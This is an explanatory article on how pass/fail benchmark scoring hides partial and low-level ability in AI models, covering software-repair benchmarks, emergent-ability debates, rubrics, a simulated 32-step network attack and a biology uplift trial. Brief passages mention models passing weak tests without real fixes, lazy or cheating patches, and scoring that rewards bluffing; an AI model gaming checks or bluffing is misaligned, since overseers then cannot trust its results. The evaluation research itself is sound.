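# Measuring partial and low-level capabilities in AI systems

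## What a capability test records and what it leaves out

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, such as write working software or answer chemistry questions. Companies run these tests before they release a model, government institutes and outside researchers run their own, and the results inform decisions about safeguards. Most of the systems tested are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text or computer code in reply. Many of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method.

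A benchmark usually yields one number, the share of tasks on which the model succeeded, which leaves out some of the model's ability. A model with *partial capability* can do some components of a task but not the whole task. A model with *low-level capability* can do the easier tasks in a domain but not the harder ones. On a demanding test, either may score zero, the same as a model that can do none of the work. *Undercounting* means recording less ability than a system has under the conditions that matter. *Position* (2025), a paper that calls for an explicit theory of capability, traces many failures of AI evaluation to treating benchmark scores as measurements of capability without defining the word.

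### One test from start to finish

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of software repair. It has 500 tasks that people have checked, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, the page where the research institute Epoch AI reports its own runs of the benchmark. Each task comes from an issue, usually a report of a fault, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's files and the text of the issue, and must edit the code to fix the fault. Together, these edits are called a *patch*.

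*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks tests of this kind into elements, including the task, the system and its working conditions, the criteria for a good answer, and the metric. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the technical report that accompanied the model's release, covers all of these. Of the test's 500 tasks, Anthropic used only the 45 valid ones estimated to take a software engineer more than an hour to fix.

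A test result also depends on the conditions under which the model is run. A language model cannot open a file by itself, so a surrounding program, called the *harness* or scaffold, controls what text the model sees, supplies its tools and ends the run. Carro and colleagues also count settings, computing hardware and limits on text or queries among the conditions. These vary between testers, so two published SWE-bench Verified scores may come from different tests. Epoch AI, for example, runs only the 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks that it could validate on its own machines, and it substantially upgraded its scaffold in February 2026.

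When the model has finished, automatic tests it has not seen grade the patch. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), a benchmark with the same style of grading, distinguishes fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the faulty code and should pass after a correct repair, from pass-to-pass tests, which already pass and should continue to pass. A task counts as resolved only if every test of both kinds passes once the patch is in place, and any other outcome scores zero. This rule is the *pass mark*, the threshold an attempt must reach to count as a success on a single task.

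Anthropic averaged the results over ten trials and checked whether the pass rate exceeded 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21 of the 45 problems (47%), two fewer than it needed to pass that threshold.

### The pass mark and the capability threshold

That 50% line represents a *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which a developer or regulator says a decision or safeguard is due. Anthropic's safety policy at the time set one such threshold at a model that reliably completes most tasks that would take an entry-level engineer at the company two to eight hours. Nobody can test for that ability directly, so the company had to choose tasks and a cut-off score to represent it.

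A pass mark discards information about each attempt before any averaging, so running more tasks does not bring it back. Someone has to rescore the patches. The cut-off score loses less information, since readers can still see that the model solved 21 of 45 tasks. However, a difference of two problems can change the yes-or-no result, and the tasks may represent the capability threshold badly. Anthropic's 45 repair tasks start at one hour of work, below the range in its policy. A model that cannot do them would probably fail at longer jobs too, but a model that solved all 45 might still fall short of the threshold.

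A passing result can also overstate what a system can do. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) cites earlier work in which patches passed permissive tests but didn't do what the developers wanted.

There are good reasons to set a pass mark. A company that has to decide whether to release a model needs a rule, preferably one written before it sees the score. Carro and colleagues grant that a ranking by a single number is "easy and actionable", though they add that it often matters more to know when and why models fail. Incomplete work is also often worthless. For example, a program with most of its faults repaired may still not run. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a study of coding agents that repair rule violations, a change with several defects counts as repaired only if the agent repairs all of them. An agent that removes a defect by deleting the feature around it gets no credit for a repair,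 but it would get credit if the score counted defects that disappeared. An all-or-nothing pass mark therefore suits a manager who wants to hand over a job and not look at it again, but it is a poor way to find out how much of the job the model can do.

### Four ways of falling below the bar

A model that fails a software repair task may still have fixed part of the problem. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gives the example of a patch that makes seven of ten fail-to-pass tests pass. The patch restores 70% of the required behaviour, but the benchmark records the task as unresolved. On *SWE-EVO* (2025), a benchmark of longer software changes, gpt-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b each resolved 2.08% of the tasks, or one in 48. On a second metric, which gives credit for partial progress, gpt-4.1 scored 4.65% and gpt-oss-120b scored 2.08%.

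Another model may repair small faults but fail on large ones. Lewis ran an openly downloadable model, Qwen3.6, on three coding benchmarks with ample room for text. With the standard harness, it solved 102 of 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 101 of 316 from SWE-bench Pro and 5 of 183 from FeatureBench. A tester who used only FeatureBench would have seen almost no ability at software work. The exact size of the drop means little because Lewis did not choose the tasks at random (those from SWE-bench Pro, for instance, are ones that need a lot of reading). Anthropic's system card shows the same pattern within a single assignment, writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 93.7% of the basic tests, above the cut-off of 90%, but 69.37% of the complex tests.

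A model may also solve a task on one run and fail it on another. Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Kozuchi Agent*, ran one model eight times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 234 tasks in every run, 92 in none, and 174 in only some. A single run solved between 334 and 343 tasks, which left about 160 failures. More than two in five of those were on tasks that the same system solved in another run. Whether such tasks count as within a model's ability depends on the scoring convention. Under Anthropic's ten-trial average, a repair that succeeds three times in ten adds three tenths of a task to the score. For the cybersecurity tests in the same document, the company reports "pass@30", which credits a task if any of 30 attempts succeeds.

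A model that fails a repair task might have succeeded under conditions that the test did not provide. In Lewis's main comparison, Qwen3.6 had a context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) of 20,480 tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. One configuration of the harness kept every old search result and test log in the window and ended the run when the window was full, even if the patch was incomplete. The model solved 43 of 169 tasks. A second configuration shortened old results as the window filled and intervened when the model repeated itself, and the same model solved 72. With a window of 262,144 tokens, the model solved almost the same number of tasks under both configurations, 102 and 101. Some of the gain in the small window came with extra work, since the second configuration took 6,517 turns in total and the first took 3,280. Lewis also tried each task only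 once per configuration, on four open-weight models in compressed form, so the figures may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

These shortfalls can occur together. On FeatureBench, Qwen3.6 resolved 5 of 183 tasks but made 24% of the target tests pass on average, so some of its failures at hard tasks were partial successes. A run that stops for lack of space can also leave a half-finished patch. Telling the shortfalls apart requires a different extra measurement for each: a score for parts of the task, easier tasks, repeated attempts, or a changed set-up.

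### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, a system's underlying capacity, from *performance*, the expression of that capacity on a particular occasion and under particular constraints (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*). Van Duijn and colleagues trace the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky in 1965. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate it without assuming anything about human knowledge. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. For example, a student who cheats performs well without competence, while one who knows the material but panics fails despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers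 readily suspect language models of the first problem but seldom consider the second.

They describe three sources of such failure in language models. First, a test may require a skill unrelated to the one being studied. In an experiment they report, Hu and Frank asked models which of two sentences was better English, and also compared the probabilities the models gave to each. Comparing probabilities often showed a better grasp of grammar, because the model did not have to state a judgement in words. Second, a model may have too little computation available. It can fail a problem when it has to answer at once but solve it when it may write out a longer chain of reasoning. Third, processes inside the network may interfere with each other. Small networks that had learned a general method for a form of addition still gave wrong answers for a while, because answers they had memorised earlier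 interfered with the method.

In software repair, Bahrami and colleagues report that a small mismatch in a command's syntax can invalidate a reasonable action and waste the turns that follow. A failure of this kind gives little evidence about whether the model understood the bug.

Failing a test is weak evidence that a system lacks an ability, because failure has many possible causes. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) treats the question as an inference to the best explanation, in which a failure shows that an ability is missing only if no equally good explanation is consistent with the ability being there. Its example is the trouble language models have had counting the letters in "strawberry". The model may receive the word as three chunks, "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters, so the failure resembles poor eyesight more than poor reasoning. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop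 for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) requires consistent failure across similar items, rather than one failed item, to establish a weakness.

### Evaluations as lower bounds

When a system completes a task, testers know that it can do at least that much, but a failure doesn't set an upper bound on its ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) base an argument about safety on this asymmetry in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Test results depend on *elicitation*, the prompting, tools, training and budget that testers use to bring out a model's ability, and testers have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out all of it. Barnett and Thiergart cite a security benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one type. With a new scaffold from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them in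 one attempt each and all of them in several. They add that a system that is only partly competent at the component skills of a dangerous capability might pick up what it lacks from material it reads while in use. *Frontier Lag* (2026) similarly argues that a claim about capability that doesn't describe the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration.

In its system card, by contrast, Anthropic treats failure on one suite of research tasks as "strong evidence against" the model having reached a threshold, because a model unable to do most of them would not meet expectations for an entry-level researcher. This inference holds if the failure reflects the best the model can do, but Barnett and Thiergart object that testers cannot currently verify this. Failures are still useful evidence. The 92 repairs that Bahrami and colleagues' system failed in all eight runs are more likely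 to reflect a real limit than a repair it failed once. But all eight runs used the same model and harness, so the evidence is about that combination.

Successes also need checking. A model can pass a coding test without having the ability being tested, either because weak tests miss the faults in its patch or because it remembers the patch from its training data. The lower bound that a success sets on capability is therefore only as reliable as the grader. A success by itself is also limited evidence about other tasks. Barnett and Thiergart allow statistical predictions from a benchmark to other tasks drawn from the same set, but warn that real work does not come from such a set.

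### Why ability below the bar matters

A test of a model working alone doesn't measure how useful the model is to a person who can supply the abilities it lacks. Of 18 Anthropic staff who tried Claude Opus 4.5 on their own research tasks, 9 estimated that it raised their productivity by 100% or more, although none believed it could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job. These are employees' estimates of their employer's product.

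The next model may cross the threshold, and anyone planning safeguards needs to see that coming. Two successive verdicts of "below the threshold" look the same whether the score went from 10% to 12% or from 10% to 47%. METR, an organisation that measures AI systems' abilities, reports in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that by Claude Opus 4.6, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had reached their ceiling, and the company based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

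## How a pass mark hides progress below it

A pass mark can make steady improvement look like a long stretch of nothing followed by a leap. Suppose that every attempt at a task has a quality, Z, on a continuous scale, and that the pass mark is a point c on that scale. The recorded score, Y, is then an indicator, a variable that takes only the values one and zero:

Y = 1 if Z > c, and Y = 0 otherwise.

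In software repair, Z could be the share of required tests that pass after the patch is applied, with c just under 100%. If four successive models reach 20%, 50%, 80% and 100% on the same task, they score 0, 0, 0 and 1. Someone who saw only these scores would conclude that the first three models were equally useless and that the ability to repair software appeared suddenly in the fourth.

Benchmarks average pass/fail results over many tasks, so the published score estimates the probability that the quality of an attempt exceeds the pass mark. Averaging makes the jump from failing to passing more gradual, since a model reaches the pass mark on some tasks before others. The average is still a poor measure of improvement, because the same gain in quality can change it a lot or hardly at all, depending on how far most attempts are from the pass mark.

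### Ten steps that must all succeed

Many tasks consist of steps that must all go right. If a model has the same chance p of success at each of ten steps, given that the earlier steps succeeded, its chance of completing the task is p^10.

| Success rate per step | Success rate on the whole task | Average steps completed before the first failure or the end |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 2.3 |
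| 80% | 11% | 3.6 |
| 90% | 35% | 5.9 |
| 95% | 60% | 7.6 |

On a ten-step task, a model whose success rate per step rises from 50% to 80% makes less than half as many errors, but it still fails the whole task about nine times in ten. Raising the rate per step from 90% to 95% increases the whole-task rate by 25 percentage points. The whole-task rate alone therefore makes most of the progress appear to come at the end. The average number of completed steps rises much more evenly. Anthropic used a pass rate of 50% as its cut-off for Claude Opus 4.5 on hard software repairs. On a ten-step task, reaching that rate requires a success rate of about 93% at every step.

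Longer tasks make the effect stronger. A model with a 90% chance of success at each step completes 59% of five-step tasks, 35% of ten-step tasks, 12% of twenty-step tasks and 0.5% of fifty-step tasks.

Some steps may be harder than others. A model that succeeds 95% of the time at nine steps and 5% of the time at the tenth completes about 3% of tasks, roughly the same as a model that succeeds 70% of the time at every step. But the first model is more useful to a person who can reliably do its weak step, because together they finish about 63% of tasks. Taking over any one step from the second model raises completion only to about 4%.

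The calculation assumes that p is the same on every task. But a model tends to do well at most steps of some tasks and badly at most steps of others, which raises the whole-task rate for a given average step rate. In the extreme case, a model gets all ten steps right on half of the tasks and none right on the other half, so its step rate and its whole-task rate are both 50%. A model that notices and repairs its mistakes also does better than the formula predicts. A tester therefore cannot calculate the step rate from the whole-task score without recording the steps.

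### The share above a cut

The same distortion appears when the task has no steps. Suppose the quality of a model's attempts follows a normal distribution, and the next model's distribution has the same shape but is 0.3 standard deviations higher. If the pass mark is the old model's average, the pass rate rises from 50% to 62%, but if the pass mark is two standard deviations above that average, the pass rate rises only from 2.3% to 4.5%.

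Further gains of the same size would take the pass rate to 8%, 14%, 21% and 31%. A chart of these results appears to show progress speeding up, although each model improved on the last by the same amount. Reporting ratios instead makes gains at low pass rates look large. The move from 2.3% to 4.5% is small in percentage points but nearly doubles the pass rate, while an equal gain in ability from 50% to 62% raises it by about a quarter.

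Andrew Ho made this argument in 2008 about "percent proficient", the share of pupils who score above a set mark on a school test. Two schools whose pupils improve equally can report very different gains if one school's pupils started close to the mark and the other's started far below it. A school can also raise its figure by helping only the pupils just under the mark.

Testers who knew that the distribution was normal could undo the distortion, since pass rates of 2.3% and 4.5% correspond to pass marks 2.0 and 1.7 standard deviations above the average. But this calculation depends on the shape of the curve far from its centre, where testers have little data. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, those rates mean about two passes versus four or five, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

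### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers ran into this problem while studying how language models improve with size. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described *emergent abilities*, meaning abilities that large models have, small models lack, and nobody would predict by extrapolating from the small ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), gives three-digit addition as an example. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network, a common measure of its size) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

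A sum is right only if every digit is right, so addition is a small version of the ten-step task. If each answer has three digits and the errors are independent, these scores imply success rates per digit of about 22%, 43% and 93%. For each doubling of model size, accuracy on whole sums rose by about 6 percentage points between the first two models and about 19 between the last two. Over the same intervals, the implied rate per digit rose by about 19 points per doubling and then about 13. The faster rise in whole-sum accuracy may therefore not reflect faster improvement in the models' grasp of arithmetic.

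Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this into a general explanation. They started from the observation that a model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, tends to fall smoothly as the model grows. For illustration, they let the loss per token fall as a power of the model's size N, which can take the form (N/a)^(−b) with a and b positive. The chance of producing one correct token is then

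p = exp(−(N/a)^(−b)),

which rises smoothly towards one. If an answer has K tokens and all of them must be correct, accuracy is about p^K, which stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then climbs steeply. The expected number of wrong tokens, K(1 − p), falls smoothly over the same range. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that token errors are not really independent, but they found that the approximation reproduced the general shape of the published curves.

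Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using four models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, now several generations old. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. When the same answers were scored by token edit distance, which counts the changes needed to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly. The researchers also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models gave exactly correct answers more often than chance. A single pass through a 100-question test cannot register a success rate below 1%, so weak models tend to score zero.

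Schaeffer and colleagues could not rescore other companies' models this way, so they turned to published results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks with 39 preferred metrics. In a set of cases that an earlier researcher had labelled by hand, emergent abilities appeared under only four metrics, and two of these, exact string match and multiple choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Exact string match gives credit only for an output identical to the target, and multiple choice grade gives credit only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced multiple choice grade with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer, the jumps disappeared for LaMDA, a family of Google models. They also deliberately produced jumps in image-processing networks, where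 nobody had reported emergence, by choosing harsher metrics.

Changing the metric removed the sharp bend in the curves but did not change the models' answers. The small GPT-3 models were still bad at arithmetic, but they were getting better, and accuracy on a small test did not show the improvement.

Berti and colleagues doubt that the jumps disappear so completely. They point out that the plots with extra test questions use a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. They also question token edit distance as a measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and an answer of 2724 has only one wrong digit but is 7,000 too low. This objection applies to any metric that gives partial credit, because a finer metric reveals progress towards an ability only if it measures something the ability requires. Wei and colleagues had also found a few tasks,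 including modular arithmetic and a periodic table task, on which performance jumped even under metrics that gave partial credit.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that some jumps remain when the metric is changed. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared them by *pre-training loss*, the loss on that text, instead of by size. On eight of twelve test sets, scores improved from the beginning as the loss fell. The other four were harder: MMLU and C-Eval, which consist of multiple-choice exam questions, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The models did no better than guessing on these four until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually.

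Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and found the same tipping point. The Brier score did improve before that point, but they argue that this improvement did not reflect knowledge. On questions with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A averages a Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75. Lower is better, so the second model scores much better even though neither has learned anything about which answers are correct. Du and colleagues believe that the smooth LaMDA curves have the same flaw, and by their reckoning only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing.

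This finding has limits. Du and colleagues tried continuous metrics on the exam questions but not on the word problems. The figure of 2.2 applies only to models trained on the same text, split into tokens the same way. Scores also rose gradually after the tipping point, less abruptly than the jump from 8% to 80% on addition problems.

Most studies of scaling train one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds at each size and varied the random seed, which determines a network's starting values and the order of its training examples. In one experiment, they trained small networks on addition examples up to 35 digits long and tested them at 40 digits. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that succeeded and one that failed. As the networks grew, the most common result jumped, but the share of runs with at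 least 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually. A researcher who trained one network at each size could therefore see either a jump or a smooth line, depending on the seeds.

The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. The clusters also appeared in a real language model, the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, when the researchers reset its last layers and retrained it with 80 different seeds on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, one cluster scored near zero because its models did not produce valid multiple-choice answers, while the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. With the same mixture, the 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently scored around or above that level. The split in the smaller model was largely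 due to whether it had learned the answer format, so it is weak evidence that models gain knowledge suddenly. It remains unknown whether the largest commercial systems vary in the same way, because training many large models from scratch would cost too much.

Other evidence is mixed. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang of several thousand publicly available models, which found no sharp transition with size on any of twelve benchmarks. They also describe experiments by Gu and colleagues in which models abruptly began to memorise facts from invented biographies once the model was large enough or the biographies made up enough of the training text. The change was abrupt even when measured by loss. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of pass/fail metrics but reports abrupt changes in continuous measurements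 taken inside small networks. In 2026, van Duijn and colleagues still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a pass mark alone can make smooth improvement look like a jump, and that this explains much of the apparent emergence in the cases they could rescore, though not necessarily every jump. Du and colleagues showed that performance on some tests stays at chance even under continuous metrics, while the model improves at other things. Zhao and colleagues showed that a single training run can either learn a skill or fail to, even though the probability of success changes gradually. A finer score can distinguish a model with partial capability from one with none, but only if it corrects for guessing.

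### What a third grade restores

Even one extra grade can recover much of the information a pass mark discards. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) studies language-model judges, which grade other models' answers against a list of criteria. Cole treats each pass/fail verdict as the result of comparing a hidden score with one cut-off, the same set-up as Z and c. If every score's distance from the cut-off were halved, or if every distance were doubled, no score would cross the cut-off. Cole calls such a change a *stretch*, and it leaves every verdict the same, however many answers the judge grades.

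Suppose one model's attempts average two points below the pass mark, with a standard deviation of one point, and another model's attempts average one point below it, with a standard deviation of half a point. If both follow a normal distribution, both models pass 2.3% of the time, although the second model's typical failure is half as far from passing. If the grader also gives a middle grade to failed attempts within 1.5 points of the pass mark, the first model earns at least the middle grade on 31% of its attempts, and the second on 84%.

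Cole proves a general version of this result for normally distributed scores. A pass rate alone can't determine both the average and the spread, because many combinations of the two give the same rate. Combining several pass/fail criteria doesn't help, since each has its own range of undetectable changes. A third grade adds a second cut-off, and two fixed cut-offs are enough to determine both the average and the spread. A fourth or fifth grade resolves no further ambiguity of this kind. If the scores aren't normally distributed, the third grade still adds information but may not be enough to determine both.

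Cole then checked the result on MATH and SciBench, collections of mathematical and scientific problems. A judge model graded solutions on seven criteria, with 0 for not met, 0.5 for partly met and 1 for fully met. About 17% of the grades were 0.5, which a pass/fail rule would have counted as failures. Cole fitted the statistical model to these grades and stretched the scores on one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5, which gave 14 cases across the two collections. All 14 stretches showed up in the three-grade results, but none did in the pass/fail verdicts. With 1,024 samples, a statistical test would detect each one at least 96.5% of the time. That figure assumes the tester knows both distributions exactly, so a real test would do worse.

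A third grade makes grading harder, because the grader must keep two cut-offs steady instead of one. In Cole's data, the cut-offs drifted by more than sampling error could explain. Changes within a grade also remain hidden, so a solution can go from barely partial to nearly complete and still score 0.5.

Some false improvements look real on any scale, however fine. If a more polished style raises the judge's scores on all the criteria in the same pattern as better work would, a tester cannot tell from the scores which of the two happened. Cole constructed an artificial case in which two sets of scores had identical grades on every criterion, although the implied accuracy of the underlying answers differed by 18 percentage points. A tester can detect such a difference only with outside evidence, such as a set of known correct answers.

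Cole's immediate concern is training, where a judge's verdicts serve as rewards. The stretches in the experiments were artificial, and the statistical model fitted MATH and SciBench only approximately and failed on a third collection, HealthBench. But the basic argument about a single cut-off does not depend on these assumptions, and it applies equally to a capability test. If a grader has already judged an answer partly correct, recording that judgement takes almost no extra work.

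### Wrong answers and "I don't know"

Pass/fail grading also scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer, a blank or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a score but never lower it. If an answer has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns a tenth of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing.

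Kalai and colleagues compare two imaginary models that know the same things. Model A says when it is unsure, and Model B always guesses. Suppose that both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and that Model B guesses correctly on 4 of the other 40. Model B scores 64% and Model A scores 60%, although Model B gave 36 wrong answers and Model A gave none. Recognising the limits of one's knowledge is an ability, but the benchmark gives Model A no credit for it and ranks the model lower for using it. That ability may be more useful than four lucky guesses to a doctor or an engineer who has to act on the answers.

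Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring also encourages developers, who optimise their models for such tests, to build models that bluff. They want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks, because adding a few separate tests for false statements would leave the incentive in place. If the 100-question test deducted one point for each wrong answer, Model A would keep its 60 points and Model B would drop to 28. Guessing would then raise a model's expected score only when it had a better than even chance of being right.

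## Scoring parts of a task

Partial credit is a score between zero and full marks for an incomplete or imperfect attempt. To award it, a tester has to decide which parts of the work count and how much each is worth. Counting every part equally is also a choice of weights. One way to score the parts is to write a list of weighted criteria, usually called a *rubric* when the work is open-ended, such as a written plan. If the task has a natural order, testers can record *milestones*, defined intermediate steps that an attempt either reaches or doesn't. They can also grade quality on a continuous scale, for example by how many moves a player needs to solve a puzzle.

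### Weighted criteria, blockers and gates

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that the freelance engineering company Toptal built from 100 software changes. An engineer who knows a project writes a request for a change, typically in about 150 words, and solves it first. The engineer's solution typically changes about 470 lines of code.

The same engineer decides how to grade the task. A typical task has ten criteria, most of them automatic checks of how the program behaves, with weights that add up to one. A score of 35% means that the model met criteria carrying 35% of the weight the engineer assigned, not that it did 35% of the work in hours or lines of code. Vrdoljak and colleagues ran seven models five times on each task.

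| Model | Runs with full credit | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.6% | 67.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.4% | 63.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.6% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.8% | 40.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 1.0% | 33.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.0% | 32.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.0% | 32.2% |

The bottom four models typically earn between a fifth and a half of a task's weight, but with pass/fail grading they would all score between 1.0% and 3.8% and look nearly incapable. Partial credit also shows that Gemini 3.8 Flash is clearly better than the other three. Pass/fail scores could hardly establish this, because Gemini had 19 successful runs and DeepSeek had 15. Partial credit doesn't separate Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok, whose scores differ by less than the margin of error.

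Simply adding up the criteria would create a new problem, because a change that lacks something essential could still score well on everything else. Vrdoljak and colleagues wanted the score to reflect whether a project's maintainer would accept the change, so they added two rules. A *blocker* is a criterion that a change must meet to score above a cap, such as 0.60. A *gate* is a condition that carries no weight but sets the whole score to zero if the change violates it. For example, a gate may forbid the model to alter the project's existing tests. If cᵢ is the credit earned on criterion i, wᵢ is its weight and κ is the cap, the score is

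- 0, if any gate fails;
- the smaller of Σwᵢcᵢ and κ, if every gate passes but a blocker fails;
- Σwᵢcᵢ, otherwise.

Suppose a task has ten equally weighted criteria, and failing a blocker caps the score at 0.60. A change that meets eight criteria but fails a blocker drops from 0.80 to 0.60, while one that meets four and fails the same blocker keeps its 0.40. The cap lowers only scores above 0.60, so weak attempts still score higher than attempts that meet no criteria.

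Blockers lowered the score of 274 of the 3,495 runs, and gates set 80 scores to zero. Without these rules, Claude Opus 5.5 would gain 3.7 points, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 would gain 2.9 each, and Qwen 3.8 Max would gain 1.2. By Vrdoljak and colleagues' own figures, Grok would move from last place to fifth, just ahead of Qwen, although they write that the ranking would not change. The rules can affect the scores on a single task much more. Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok scored zero on every run of a task about cancelling queued jobs, while DeepSeek averaged 75.6%. Vrdoljak and colleagues give this task as the clearest case of a gate at work.

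A partial score should also be zero when a submission makes no progress. An empty patch already passes a benchmark's pass-to-pass tests, so a score based on the share of passing tests could reward it. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, the task author's solution must score exactly 1, and both the untouched project and a change that only adds a comment must score 0 on every criterion. Many tasks also come with trial patches that the grader must classify correctly, including valid alternatives, lazy attempts and attempts to cheat. This takes a lot of skilled work. Thirty-nine engineers helped to write tasks, and the final 100 tasks came from 17 of them.

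The gap between the two columns would probably be smaller on ordinary engineering work, because Vrdoljak and colleagues selected tasks that were difficult for current models. They also discarded and repeated runs that reached the limit on steps or output, including 55 by Gemini and 27 by Claude Opus 5.5. Someone using these models at work could not ignore such failures. The researchers do not report how the scores would change if other engineers had set the weights.

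### Rubrics that subtract marks

Many kinds of work have no automatic test. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) gave models packets of ten to twelve documents about invented military crises and asked for a mission analysis, the stage of planning in which staff define the problem before proposing solutions. Experts wrote 1,257 pass/fail requirements for ten scenarios and rated the importance of each before grading began. A response earns 9 points for meeting a critically important requirement, 5 for an important one and 2 for a useful detail. Some items describe mistakes, such as treating an uncertain report as fact, and a response loses 5 or 9 points for each one it makes.

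The score is the points earned, minus the points lost through mistakes, divided by the points available. If a plan earns 60 of 100 available points but makes two mistakes that lose 9 points each, it scores 0.42. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues allowed scores below zero so that a floor would not hide harmful errors.

They also report the unweighted share of items that each model got right. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right and had a weighted score of 0.574. The unweighted share counts an avoided mistake as a correct item, so a blank page would get some items right but have a weighted score of zero. Neither number shows how close a model is to a competent planner, because the benchmark includes no plans written by people.

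Scoring omissions and mistakes separately shows a difference that a single score would hide. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest listed mistakes, 3.1 per plan, but ranked fifth on how many of the required points it covered. The grades are uncertain. Four planners who graded a sample agreed only moderately (0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and agreement was 0.41 with the model that served as judge included.

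### Progress through a 32-step network attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network to test whether models can carry out a long cyberattack. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. Each step counts equally, so the score is the average number of steps completed. The network has no active defenders, which makes it easier to attack than many real targets.

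Before April 2026, no model had completed all 32 steps. A test that recorded only completions would have given every model zero, although Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* then reported the first completions, by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

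The step counts gave a warning that completions could not, but half the steps is not necessarily half the difficulty or half of the 20 hours. The averages can also mislead. Mythos Preview's three complete attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed in total, so its seven incomplete attempts averaged about 18 steps. That is only slightly further than Claude Opus 4.6 got on average. The bigger change was that some attempts now went all the way, which readers can see only if they have both the average and the number of completions. (Both depend on how much text the models may process, and models got further with more.)

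Milestones can also show where a model failed. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete a second exercise, an attack on industrial control systems. It got stuck earlier, in the ordinary computer network, so its failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the industrial equipment.

### A laboratory trial with few finishers

All-or-nothing scoring causes the same difficulty in studies of people who use AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to have access to either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models from mid-2025. The participants worked on five laboratory tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

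The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with language models achieved it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%), so the models gave no detectable help on this measure. But completion was much rarer than Hong and colleagues had planned for, which was 40.4% with language models and 18.8% without. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

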